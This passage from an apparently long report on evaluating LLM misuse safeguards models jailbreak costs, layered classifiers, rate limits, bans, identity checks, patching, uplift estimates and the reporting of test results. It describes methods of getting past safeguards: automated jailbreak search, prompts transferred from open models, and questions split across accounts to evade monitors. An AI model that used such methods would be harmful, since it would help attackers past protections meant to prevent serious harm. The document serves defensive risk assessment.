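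Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that had no probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. These figures measure search effort. One high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts does not mean that p is 1 in 198,000, because the testers kept changing their prompts, and whoever finds a working jailbreak can use it repeatedly.

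### What the most resistant models have in common

The models that resisted every candidate in FAR.AI's tests come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both worked on layered defences for more than a year. Anthropic has used Constitutional Classifiers since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers of defence with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. Timm and colleagues think this work explains the models' resistance. They recommend that other developers monitor the model's reasoning and internal signals as well as prompts and answers.

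That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Timm and colleagues tested the models from outside, so they could not switch off one layer of defence to measure its effect, and the same two companies may simply have better refusal training. Anthropic's experiment provides more direct evidence for the same conclusion, at least for one older model, because it kept the prompts the same and changed only the combination of defences.

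### Layers help only if their errors differ

The case for layers is often called the Swiss cheese model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares each protection to a slice with holes, where an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. The holes may line up often, however. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) warns that layers which fail for the same reasons protect little better than a single layer, and that models from different companies make correlated errors. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites research in which such models agreed on most of the cases that both got wrong. Buying a monitor from a second company therefore does not guarantee an independent check.

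Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact relationship for two gates that examine the same prompt. If the gates let through shares q₁ and q₂ of attacks, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share that passes both is

q₁q₂ + ρ√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂))

If each gate lets through 10%, the pair lets through 1% when their failures are independent, 5.5% when the correlation ρ between their failures is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1. A second gate with correlated failures still helps as long as it blocks something the first lets through, but multiplying the two failure rates can make the pair look several times safer than it is.

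The test used Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak refusal training, seven safeguards and 100 harmful requests. An automated search succeeded on 74% of requests without safeguards and on 3% with a guard model, a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers. Of the other six safeguards, five made no clear difference and one reduced the success rate to 65%. With all six in place, the search succeeded on 57% of requests, compared with the 47% predicted from their separate results. Combining them therefore gave less than half the predicted improvement over the best of the six alone.

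The guard model's strength also depended on the attack method. A second method, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, got past the guard model on 19% of requests with a thirtieth of the search budget. A value of m measured against one attack may therefore be several times too low for another, so an evaluator should test the whole set of defences with more than one method.

Combining defences that use different information seems to help. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier blocked more jailbreaks than combining two classifiers. Their errors may differ because the probe uses the internal signals of the model it protects, while a separate classifier uses only the text.

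### What blocking costs

On a service with 10 million requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous and the monitor catches 95% of those, it would correctly block 95 requests a day, and about 98% of its refusals would be of harmless requests. These volumes are invented, but the same problem arises whenever dangerous requests are rare.

Refusals also affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase in refusals for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Reporting only the average across all users hides the effect on chemists and biologists, who may have the most legitimate use for the answers.

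Combining safeguards can cause more false refusals than separate tests suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a model on 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Without safeguards, the model refused 8%. When seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of the prompts were refused with at least one of them, but 83% were refused with all seven together. The extra refusals came from interactions between safeguards, since two of them changed the model's input. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer borderline prompts, so these percentages do not predict the refusal rate for a typical user.

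Monitoring also delays every user's answer if the developer waits until the answer is complete to check it. Sharma and colleagues' answer classifier instead checks the answer after each token and can stop it partway, but by then the attacker has the first part. During their test, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, and one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found the error. Evaluators should test the whole service, including the software that stops the answer.

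Better classifiers cannot solve the harder problem of dual-use questions, which have both harmless and harmful uses. Timm and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to get a gun in order to shoot at a crowd. If the person leaves out the purpose, the question becomes an ordinary one about getting a gun. A filter that allows this question will help some attackers, but blocking it means refusing many people with lawful reasons to ask.

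FAR.AI tried to keep such questions out of its test set, although experts still disagreed about some of the chemistry and explosives requests. Good results on that test are therefore weak evidence about an attacker who can break a plan into questions that each have an innocent use. To tell that attacker from a student or an engineer, a developer needs information that no single answer contains, such as who is asking and what else the account has requested.

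## Rate limits, account bans and patching

A developer can see an account's whole history as well as single requests and answers. It can cap the number of requests, close accounts that keep making suspicious ones, and patch the model once someone finds a working jailbreak. Rate limits and bans don't change p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but rate limits slow the attacker down, and bans mean that failed attempts can lose the attacker an account. Patching limits how long a successful prompt keeps working.

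### Rate limits

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. An account that can send r requests a day takes 1/(p × r) days to make them. At p = 0.001 and r = 100, that is ten days. At p = 0.75, the attacker needs only 1.3 attempts on average, so the limit would hardly delay them.

An attacker who uses several accounts divides the delay from a rate limit by the number of accounts, so ten accounts cut a ten-day delay to one day. How much a rate limit deters people therefore depends on how hard it is for them to get more accounts.

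A rate limit slows down attackers who want many answers, even if their prompt is reliable. The illustrative API abuser needs about 13,300 attempts to get 10,000 answers, which would take 133 days on one account. The illustrative group could collect its 200 answers on one account in under three days with a reliable prompt, but would need about 2,000 days to collect them by sampling.

A cap of 100 requests a day would also be too low for many honest customers whose software calls the model. The developer can instead cap refusals by the model or its filters. If the cap were five refusals a day, for example, a sampler at p = 0.001 would need about 200 days per answer. If the safeguards refuse 0.05% of harmless traffic, as Anthropic's latest classifiers did, an honest customer would reach that cap only at about 10,000 requests a day. The attacker with the reliable prompt could still get about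 15 answers a day.

### What a ban costs the attacker

Suppose that each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability d and that a new account costs A. Let C be the average cost of a success. The attacker pays c for an attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, in which case the attacker loses an account with probability d and is back at the start. Hence

C = c + (1 − p)(d × A + C)

which gives

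C = c/p + A × d × (1 − p)/p

The first term is the cost of the attempts. In the second, (1 − p)/p is the average number of failures per success, and each failure costs d × A in lost accounts.

An account can also end in one of two ways: a success, with probability p at each attempt, or a ban, with probability d(1 − p). The chance that the success comes first is

p / (p + d(1 − p))

The table keeps the illustrative price of 2 cents per attempt and adds invented values for d (0.05) and the price of an account ($20 or $200).

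| p | Cost per answer, no bans | Cost per answer, A = $20 | Cost per answer, A = $200 | Chance that one account succeeds before its ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $20 | $1,019 | $10,010 | 2% |
| 0.05 | $0.40 | $19.40 | $190 | 51% |
| 0.75 | $0.03 | $0.36 | $3.36 | 98% |

At p = 0.001, an attacker loses about 50 accounts for each success. Bans reduce the chance of success for the hobbyist with $20 from 63% to 2%, because a second account would use up the whole budget.

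Bans can also change which method an attacker chooses. Suppose a search costs $14,200, the lower bound for the two strongest models in FAR.AI's tests. Without bans, the group that needs 200 answers should sample, which costs $4,000. With bans and $20 accounts, sampling costs about $204,000, so the group should search. Bans reduce the number of answers at which searching becomes cheaper from 711 to 14. If a search costs $278, bans make searching cheaper even for a single answer.

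Treating d as constant is a simplification. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists repeated violations among the grounds for a ban, which suggests that the risk grows with each violation. If a provider always closed an account at its 20th failure, the average cost per answer would stay the same, but an attacker with a reliable prompt who wanted only a few answers would almost never lose an account.

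The formula also assumes that successes go unnoticed. If a provider reviews answers afterwards and a success leads to a ban with probability s, each answer costs a further A × s. With s = 0.05 and $20 accounts, that adds $1, which nearly quadruples the cost for the attacker with the reliable prompt but barely changes it for the sampler. A provider that bans only for refused requests therefore adds little to the costs of the attackers who have the best prompts.

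### Searching also uses up accounts

A search consists largely of failed tests. In the example, 2,000 failed tests on the guarded service would get about 100 of the attacker's accounts banned, at a cost of $2,000, which would raise the cost of the search from $278 to $2,278. Search would then become cheaper than sampling at three answers, down from 14 without bans. Harsher bans would not change this number much, because they add the same cost per failure to both methods. Sampling a single answer takes about 1,000 failures, while the search takes 2,000 in total, however many answers follow.

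On the strongest models, the attacker would lose far more accounts during the search. FAR.AI's lower bound corresponds to about 34,000 attempts, which would add about $34,000 in lost accounts. The break-even point would be 48 answers instead of 14. The API abuser, who faces the cheaper search, would need about $5,900 for the search and all 10,000 answers. With a budget of $5,000, this attacker could afford about 7,600 answers.

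An attacker who searches on another model, such as an open one, does not risk accounts on the target service, but the prompt must also work on the target. If a share t of these prompts transfers, the average cost is $278/t, which is below $2,278 when t is above about 12%. Transfer is hard to predict. It ranged from 15% of requests in Ehghaghi and colleagues' test to all requests in Struppek and colleagues' test. A developer can estimate t by trying jailbreaks found on open models against its own model.

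Published automated searches have needed many requests and set off many flags (about 660,000 requests in one case that *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes), so monitoring for patterns across accounts is worthwhile. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts, adds up weak signs of misuse within each group, and passes the most suspicious groups to a language model for a decision. In simulated traffic, it caught attacks spread over many accounts about 30% earlier than a monitor that checked each conversation separately, and it added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same prompt on several accounts. Its advantage over the single-conversation monitor shrank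 as the volume of harmless traffic grew.

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that judges groups of requests together. The monitor stopped standard automated searches, but attackers who adapted to it still succeeded. It also blocked 3.5% of harmless traffic, compared with 0.35% for a monitor that judged each request separately.

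Linking accounts also makes each ban more expensive for the attacker. If an attacker uses 50 accounts that cost $20 each and one ban exposes them all, the attacker loses $1,000 instead of $20.

### Identity checks

A is the total burden on an attacker of replacing an account, including time and the risk of giving a name. A provider can increase A with know-your-customer checks, which require users to prove who they are, as bank customers must. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer requires a login through a government identity service, so a banned user has trouble opening a new account and may attract suspicion by trying.

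If such a check raised A from $20 to $200, the API abuser's cost per answer with a reliable prompt would rise from 36 cents to $3.36. After a $278 search on another model, the rest of the $5,000 budget would buy about 1,400 answers instead of all 10,000. If the check limited each person to one account, the hobbyist could not buy a second account at any price.

Identity checks at sign-up do little against stolen access, since the rightful owner has already passed them. Someone who samples with stolen API keys pays nothing per attempt, but at p = 0.001 and d = 0.05 uses up about 50 keys per answer. Whether this deters them depends on the price of stolen keys. At $1 each, an answer costs $50. Customers of a reseller may not notice a ban if the reseller moves them to another account. A safety team should therefore estimate A separately for each attacker profile, using the price of illegal access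 as the value of A for API abusers.

Checks also burden honest users. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, note that stronger identification reduces users' access and privacy. A developer could limit this burden by requiring proof of identity only for the most dangerous subjects. Clymer and colleagues mention that verified university virologists could have access to capabilities closed to everyone else. Proof of identity would also give the developer some information about who is asking, which a filter cannot get from a dual-use question.

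### Patching and bounties

A developer who learns of a jailbreak can train the model or its filters to block it. The attacker then has to search again. If a search takes effort F, the prompt it finds works for L days, and the attacker can use v answers a day, the search adds F/(v × L) to the effort per answer.

Suppose the illustrative group can use two answers a day, because each new question depends on the results of the last step. If a prompt that costs $278 to find lasts 30 days, the search adds $4.63 to the cost of each answer. If the developer patches it within a day, the search adds $139 per answer, and without bans, sampling would be cheaper at $20 per answer. Patching therefore favours sampling over search, and bans have the opposite effect.

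Account bans and patching are much stronger together. If accounts cost $20 each, patches are made daily and the search has to run on the guarded service, 200 answers cost about $204,000 by sampling and $228,000 by search, compared with $283 without bans or patches.

This result depends on the attacker needing answers over a long period. Someone who can ask all 200 questions at once needs only 267 attempts, which three accounts could make in a day with a limit of 100 requests each. Patching also requires the developer to notice the jailbreak. An attacker who keeps a prompt secret may be able to use it for months if the model's answers get past the output monitor.

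The evidence that patches can work quickly comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). The study gave the defender one successful example of each of six known kinds of jailbreak. A language model wrote 1,000 similar prompts for each kind, and the defender used them to retrain a filter that checks requests. Averaged over three models, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 for unseen variants. Refusals of harmless requests increased only slightly. Without the generated prompts, the success rate after retraining was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

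The lower factor matters more when an attacker modifies a patched prompt. If a patch cut p by a factor of 15, from 0.75 to 0.05, an answer would cost $19.40 with $20 accounts. That is over 50 times the price before the patch, but about one-fiftieth of the cost of starting from a plain request. The variants in the test were fixed in advance, so the test did not cover attackers who keep adapting to the new filter.

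Filters need regular retraining even if nobody reports a jailbreak. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They retrained the detector every week on its own classifications, without new human labels. With 0.1% of harmless requests wrongly flagged, retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%.

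This method works because most new jailbreaks resembled older ones. To find unfamiliar ones, Piet and colleagues separate the suspected jailbreak from its question, combine it with other questions known to be harmful, and check whether a model answers those questions. This caught some attacks that the retrained detector missed but raised more false alarms. All the jailbreaks in the dataset were written by people and meant for general use, and the researchers assume that attackers do not know about the detector, so the study provides little evidence about attackers who search for ways past it.

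A bounty gives people who find a jailbreak a reason to report it. The developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues also buys jailbreaks on black markets when their price falls below what a novice might pay. An attacker who can search for jailbreaks has no reason to pay more for one than it would cost to find, so a reward well above F should outbid that attacker. Buying jailbreaks is cheap when a model is easy to jailbreak, but it achieves little because many others remain. FAR.AI's random search, for example, found 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When jailbreaks are rare, patching each one the developer buys removes a larger share of those available.

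Peng and colleagues think bounties may help developers learn of jailbreaks in time. Developers can also watch their own traffic for new jailbreaks. This works best if most people who find jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to attackers' methods. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on patching when a single answer could do serious harm, since the damage may come before the first patch.

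### Testing bans and patches

Testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and their results vary more. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose testing bans separately. In the main test, the developer leaves the testers' accounts open. Whenever it would have closed one, it tells the testers and adds a penalty to the time they have spent, so they still have a reason to avoid bans.

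A second team measures the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods, which paid testers cannot use. The developer needs to repeat this test only when the checks change. In an invented example, a tester finds a jailbreak after 30 hours and would have lost 12 accounts by then. If the second team needs four hours to replace an account, the developer records 78 hours.

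The method measures everything in time, so it leaves out the price of accounts and any fear of the police, which may be the main deterrent for some people. It could also overstate the delay, because an attacker can prepare several accounts in advance or buy them ready-made. The novice in the safety case has up to $30,000, which would buy 1,500 accounts at $20 each. A developer should therefore record the number of bans as well as the hours, so it can recalculate the result when the price of accounts changes.

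Patching needs a different adjustment. The developer in the safety case updates its safeguards every 24 hours, but a tester with a universal jailbreak could work through the entire list of harmful requests before the first update. A real offender, who has to do practical work between questions, could not use that many answers in a day. In the test, the developer therefore patches after 24 hours or after a fixed number of fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. In the example, this number is three, the most that experts think a novice could use in a day. If the testers rarely find a jailbreak, the developer can make variations of one and give them to several testers to see how long each variation keeps working.

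The same safety case allows the developer a month to fix a serious weakness or restrict access to the model. Clymer and colleagues call this period arbitrary. In their simulation, risk passed the acceptable level three months after the release of a universal jailbreak, so a month was short enough. A month would be too long for harm that an attacker could carry out in days.

### Honest heavy users

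Bans based on refused requests fall most heavily on people who make many requests. If the safeguards refuse 0.05% of harmless requests and each refusal carries a 5% risk of a ban, a company that sends 1,000 harmless requests a day would lose its account about every 40 days, while someone who sends ten a day would lose theirs about every 11 years. A developer can reduce this unfairness by basing bans on the share of an account's requests that it refuses instead of the number, or by having a person review the account before closing it. Both changes also lower d for an attacker who hides a few dangerous requests among many ordinary ones.

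Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). It received about 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or around 11% of those appealed. Appeals amounted to only about 3.5% of bans, so the number of mistaken bans could be much higher than 42,000. The totals also include bans for opening accounts from unsupported countries and for other breaches of the terms. They cannot be used to estimate d, which would require a provider to publish how many refused requests in a given category led to a ban.

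### Tasks split into harmless parts

All these defences count failures or suspicious requests. An attacker who splits a dangerous task into innocent-looking questions may produce few of either. In the ban formula, p is then high and d is close to zero, so each answer costs little more than c.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much such an attacker gains. They needed questions that a weak model could not answer and that a model with strong safeguards would refuse. They had GPT-4.1 write thousands of multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, and kept a question only if several strong models without such safeguards agreed on the answer, Claude models refused it, and two weaker open models usually got it wrong. About 1% met these conditions, leaving 50 questions. They also made a smaller set about cybersecurity.

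In the attack, a small open model splits a question into parts, sends each part to the guarded model, and works out an answer from the replies. The table compares the share of the biology questions answered correctly using this attack, direct questioning and the best of four jailbreak methods. Each method could query the guarded model up to 12 times per question.

| Guarded model | Direct question | Best jailbreak | Split into parts |
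|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting questions into parts helped most on GPT-5, the model that best resisted jailbreaks. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions but 48% of the parts. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so a score of 50.6% suggests the attacker learned the answer to about a third of the questions. The gains on the cybersecurity questions were smaller.

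The benefit also shrinks when the attacker has a better open model. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, scored 73% on the biology questions without help and gained nothing from GPT-5. All of these models are now old, and 50 multiple-choice questions are a weak substitute for a real project. The results are therefore better evidence that splitting can get past refusals than of how much danger it adds today.

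Detection was difficult. The researchers scored detectors on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, a standard filter, scored 0.60 on the split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of both raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89. The researchers also tested a defence that stores up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and uses a model to judge them together. With a larger model as the judge, judging the stored requests together raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86.

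Even so, 87% of the detector's flags were false when it was set to catch 90% of attacks and one in 100 of an attacker's requests was harmful. When it judged each request alone, 98.5% were false. A provider that banned everyone the detector flagged would make nearly seven mistakes for each correct ban. Such a detector is more useful for choosing which accounts a person should review.

This defence also assumes that the provider can connect all of a user's requests. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues accept that attackers can spread their requests over several accounts, but argue that opening accounts costs money and may itself look suspicious. Sun and colleagues studied the harder case where the provider cannot connect the accounts. They built 91 tasks that models refuse when asked for the whole task but answer when asked for its parts, and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts.

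Sun and colleagues tested ten defences, and none stopped the attacks while refusing at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of other traffic. On kinds of task the defences had not seen, attackers succeeded on the first attempt at least 99% of the time. Sun and colleagues also proved that if attackers can retry after a refusal, their chance of success approaches certainty against any defence that relies only on the record of requests and rarely refuses harmless ones. The provider needs something outside that record, such as a reliable way to link identities, a real cost for each new identity, or control over how people use the answers.

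## Turning the estimates into a decision about safeguards

How much harm a developer should expect depends not only on the effort an attack takes, but also on how many people will try, how long they will persist, what they could do without the language model and how much damage a success would cause. Clymer and colleagues combine these quantities in an "uplift model", which estimates the risk that the AI system adds. They use the results in their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release.

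### From effort to risk

Their example concerns novices who spend more than two weeks on a project to cause large-scale harm. They define novices as people with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000.

The testers work from a set of requests that experts think such a project would require. They may reword the requests, split them, and start with the easiest. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). It then combines the testers' results, including the delay from bans, into one curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. Testers earn a bonus for doing well and should own no shares in the developer, since a shareholder might prefer to find nothing.

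The shape of the curve depends on whether the attacker samples or searches. At p = 0.001 and a limit of 100 requests a day, sampling on one account takes ten days per answer on average if there are no bans. A search that needs 2,000 tests takes 20 days, after which each answer takes minutes. A project that needs ten answers would therefore take about 100 days by sampling and about 20 by search, so a developer whose testers only sampled would overestimate the delay to an attacker who searches by a factor of five.

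The next step converts delay into risk. Let S(t) be the chance that a project succeeds after t days of work. Then

risk per year = a × D × ∫ S(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of projects a year, D is the average damage from a success, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to work. The developer calculates this once for the guarded model and once for a world in which it does not release the model. The difference is the uplift. (The published formula for the second case contains the unguarded model's success curve, apparently a misprint.)

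To get S for the guarded model, Clymer and colleagues stretch the curve for the unguarded one. If a novice makes Q requests a day and needs E(r) extra days to get r requests past the safeguards, then

S_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = S_unguarded(r/Q)

In the invented example below, safeguards double the time a project takes, so an attacker gets as far in six months with the guarded model as in three months with the unguarded one.

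| Length of project | Share of projects | Success without the model | Success with unguarded model | Success with guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 6 months | 10% | 3% | 15% | 5% |

A project's average chance of success is 0.6% without the model, 3.6% with the unguarded model and 1.1% with the guarded one. With ten projects a year, releasing the model adds 0.30 expected successes a year if it is unguarded and 0.05 if it is guarded. A developer whose limit was 0.1 added expected successes a year could release only the guarded version.

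If safeguards waste enough of a novice's time, the stretching formula gives a lower chance of success with the model than without it, making the uplift negative. A sensible attacker would stop using the model before then, so the evaluator should correct the formula by using whichever of the two chances is higher.

### The weakest assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and accept that some are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. The hardest to defend is probably that the number of projects a year is fixed, because a public jailbreak could attract people who would otherwise never have started one. Their simulation of a sudden universal jailbreak also keeps this number constant, although doubling it would double the risk.

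The formula also assumes that novices send a guarded model the same requests, in the same order, as an unguarded one. Real attackers can skip a refused question or find the answer elsewhere, which would make the guarded model more useful to them than the formula implies. Another assumption is that the model affects risk only by changing how long a project takes. This ignores cases where the model corrects a mistake the novice would never have noticed alone.

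The two-week minimum excludes quick crimes, and Clymer and colleagues say that this kind of safety case is hard to make when a few answers can cause serious harm. Their argument also depends on a claim that the model can add serious risk only by helping novices along one route. A developer worried about organised groups needs a separate estimate for those groups.

Most of the other inputs come from surveys of experts. Clymer and colleagues call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that very cautious values could burden companies with false alarms. The model is most useful for showing which guesses change the decision.

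### The three attackers with bans in force

The illustrative attackers show how such a decision can depend on a few inputs. The next table gives their average costs when each failed attempt carries a 5% risk of a ban, each account costs $20, and the attackers search on the guarded service.

| Illustrative attacker | Budget | Cost by sampling | Cost by search | Prediction | Cost with a public jailbreak |
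|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist, 1 answer | $20 | $1,019 | $2,278 | Gives up | $0.36 |
| API abuser, 10,000 answers | $5,000 | $10.2 million | $5,878 | Near the line | $3,600 |
| Group, 200 answers | $100,000 | $203,800 | $2,350 | Goes on | $72 |

The API abuser can afford about 7,600 of the 10,000 answers, so the prediction depends on whether that many would be worth $5,000. A small change in the risk of a ban could also overturn it. If the risk were 4% instead of 5%, the full set would cost about $4,800 and fit the budget.

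Some hobbyists would succeed even where the result is "gives up". If 1,000 hobbyists tried, about 20 would get the answer before losing their first account. Once a working jailbreak became public, about 980 would get it that quickly, even if the news attracted nobody new.

The next table changes one input at a time and gives the average cost of each attacker's cheapest method.

| Change | Hobbyist ($20) | API abuser ($5,000) | Group ($100,000) |
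|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,019 | $5,878 | $2,350 |
| No bans | $20 | $545 | $283 |
| Accounts cost $200 | $10,010 | $53,878 | $20,950 |
| Search on another model without bans, and the prompt transfers | $278 | $3,878 | $350 |
| Search as hard as on FAR.AI's strongest models | $1,019 | at least $51,800 | at least $48,300 |
| p before search is 0.01 | $101 | $5,878 | $2,350 |
| A working jailbreak is public | $0.36 | $3,600 | $72 |

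Identity checks that raised the price of an account to $200 would stop the API abuser, unless that attacker could search elsewhere and wanted fewer answers. They would not stop the group, which could afford to continue until accounts cost about $965 each, or a hobbyist with a public jailbreak, who would pay only $3.36 on average.

A patch for a public jailbreak also needs to cover variations of the prompt. About half of hobbyists would still succeed on their first account with the 15-fold reduction that Peng and colleagues measured for unseen variants. Only about 6% would succeed with the 240-fold reduction for new attacks of known kinds. The hobbyist's chances therefore depend largely on how easily people can modify the published prompt.

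None of the changes in the table stops the group. Daily patching and bans could together, but only if the group needs its answers over a long period and the developer notices the jailbreak quickly. If the developer can't count on both conditions, and the group's answers could lead to a catastrophe, the developer should restrict the dangerous capability to verified users or withhold the model. It could also try to remove the knowledge from the model. Clymer and colleagues mention filtering the training data and "unlearning", which tries to erase particular knowledge after training, but they note that researchers have got round current unlearning methods.

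### If a weaker model is good enough

These estimates all assume that the attacker needs this particular model, but attackers may instead use whichever adequate model has the weakest protection. That could be an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware without rate limits or bans. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that developers cannot recall a model once it has spread.

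The objection is convincing for some tasks. Martin reports that, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the recent AI-assisted attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness. Open models can also do harder work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which the open model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who can do that with an open model has little reason to pay for accounts on a guarded service.

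Before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI compared it with its leading closed model on a biology test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The open model scored only 1.2 percentage points lower, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Bans on the closed model would therefore have added almost no protection against an attacker who needed only that kind of help.

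Safeguards on a stronger model still limit attackers' access to whatever it can do that open models cannot. AISI has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023 and has consistently found closed models ahead. It now puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, and four months for overall capability in May.

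The gap also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones. A developer that relied only on public benchmarks might therefore conclude too early that its safeguards no longer matter.

The reply holds only as long as open models lack an ability that the attacker's plan needs. A developer can check this by giving the same tasks to its own model and the best open model, both without safeguards. The comparison should include the full cost of reaching the same quality. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that users of open models avoid API prices but must pay for computing, engineering and checking results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards. That makes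 the objection weaker for hobbyists than for groups, unless someone else has already published a modified copy.

The uplift model can include this alternative in the baseline. Suppose an open model in the invented example gives novices a 0.5% chance of success after one month, 4% after three and 12% after six. Their average chance without the new model is then 2.7% instead of 0.6%, and releasing the new model without safeguards adds 0.09 successes a year instead of 0.30. The new model would then meet the limit of 0.1 even without safeguards.

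That reasoning is risky if the alternative is another company's poorly guarded service. Two companies could each use the other's model as the baseline and conclude that their own adds nothing, although attackers would lose the use of both if both companies improved their safeguards. A developer should therefore calculate the uplift twice, once against open models that nobody can withdraw and once against everything available.

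Attackers can also use open and closed models together. In an experiment by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, a weak open model split up questions for a stronger guarded one. Open models may also help with search, since the *International AI Safety Report* warns that attackers can use them to find weaknesses in similar closed models. A good open model therefore makes some safeguards on a closed model less valuable and others easier to break.

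### What to report

Someone who did not run the tests can check a release decision only if the report on it contains:

- the number of attempts per request, and whether the prompt changed between them;
- the judge's instructions, model version and pass mark, with its error rates for each tested model and kind of request;
- the ASR at several budgets, with measured and forecast figures kept apart;
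- the search method, its full cost including labour, and the searches that failed;
- whether the costs include bans, and if so the assumed risk of a ban and price of an account;
- the attacker profile to which each figure applies.

Leaving out the number of attempts can make a comparison meaningless. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a published test in which one attack had an ASR of 89% and another 31%. The first attack could use the most promising of 392 answers to each request, while the second had only one answer. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that papers often defined the ASR ambiguously, and warn that such problems are often impossible to correct afterwards without detailed records. The team should therefore keep the result of every attempt, even if it publishes only totals.

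The choice of judge can matter as much. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight judges to the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models, and the ASR ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge made the older model look more vulnerable and another made the newer one look more vulnerable, while human labels showed little difference. The pass mark also mattered. When a judge scored answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Wan and colleagues recommend checking whether a comparison between models holds under more than one judge.

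Knowing a judge's overall accuracy is not enough to correct for its errors. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. It could report harmful-answer rates of 46% for one model and 60% for the other if it tends to miss harmful answers from the first and wrongly flag harmless ones from the second. Error rates also vary by subject. Timm and colleagues found that their automated checks missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology but 11% in cyber, so their results understate weaknesses in biology more than in cyber.

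A cost estimate needs to be read alongside an attacker profile, because attackers differ in how much they can afford. In the example, a $2,278 search is far beyond the hobbyist's budget but a small expense for the group.

### Signs that the estimates are wrong

After release, the developer can compare its predictions with what attackers do. The clearest warning that it underestimated the risk is attackers succeeding with budgets at which it predicted almost no chance of success. One early success is weak evidence, since with a per-attempt success probability of p = 0.001, about one attacker in 100 succeeds within ten attempts. But if the developer predicted that 2% of persistent users would succeed and it reviews 50 of them, it should find about one success. If the prediction were right, it would find five or more less than 1% of the time.

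Other signs each point to a particular input:

- If bounty hunters find jailbreaks for much less than the estimated search cost, F is too high.
- If banned users return sooner than the ban test predicted, or accounts sell for less than assumed, A is too high.
- If many unconnected accounts start sending similar prompts, a jailbreak has probably spread, and the developer should use the cost of copying one instead of finding one.
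- If people who read a random sample of unflagged answers find harmful ones, the monitor misses more than its tests suggested.
- If refused users soon return with the finished product of the help they were denied, they probably got it from another model.

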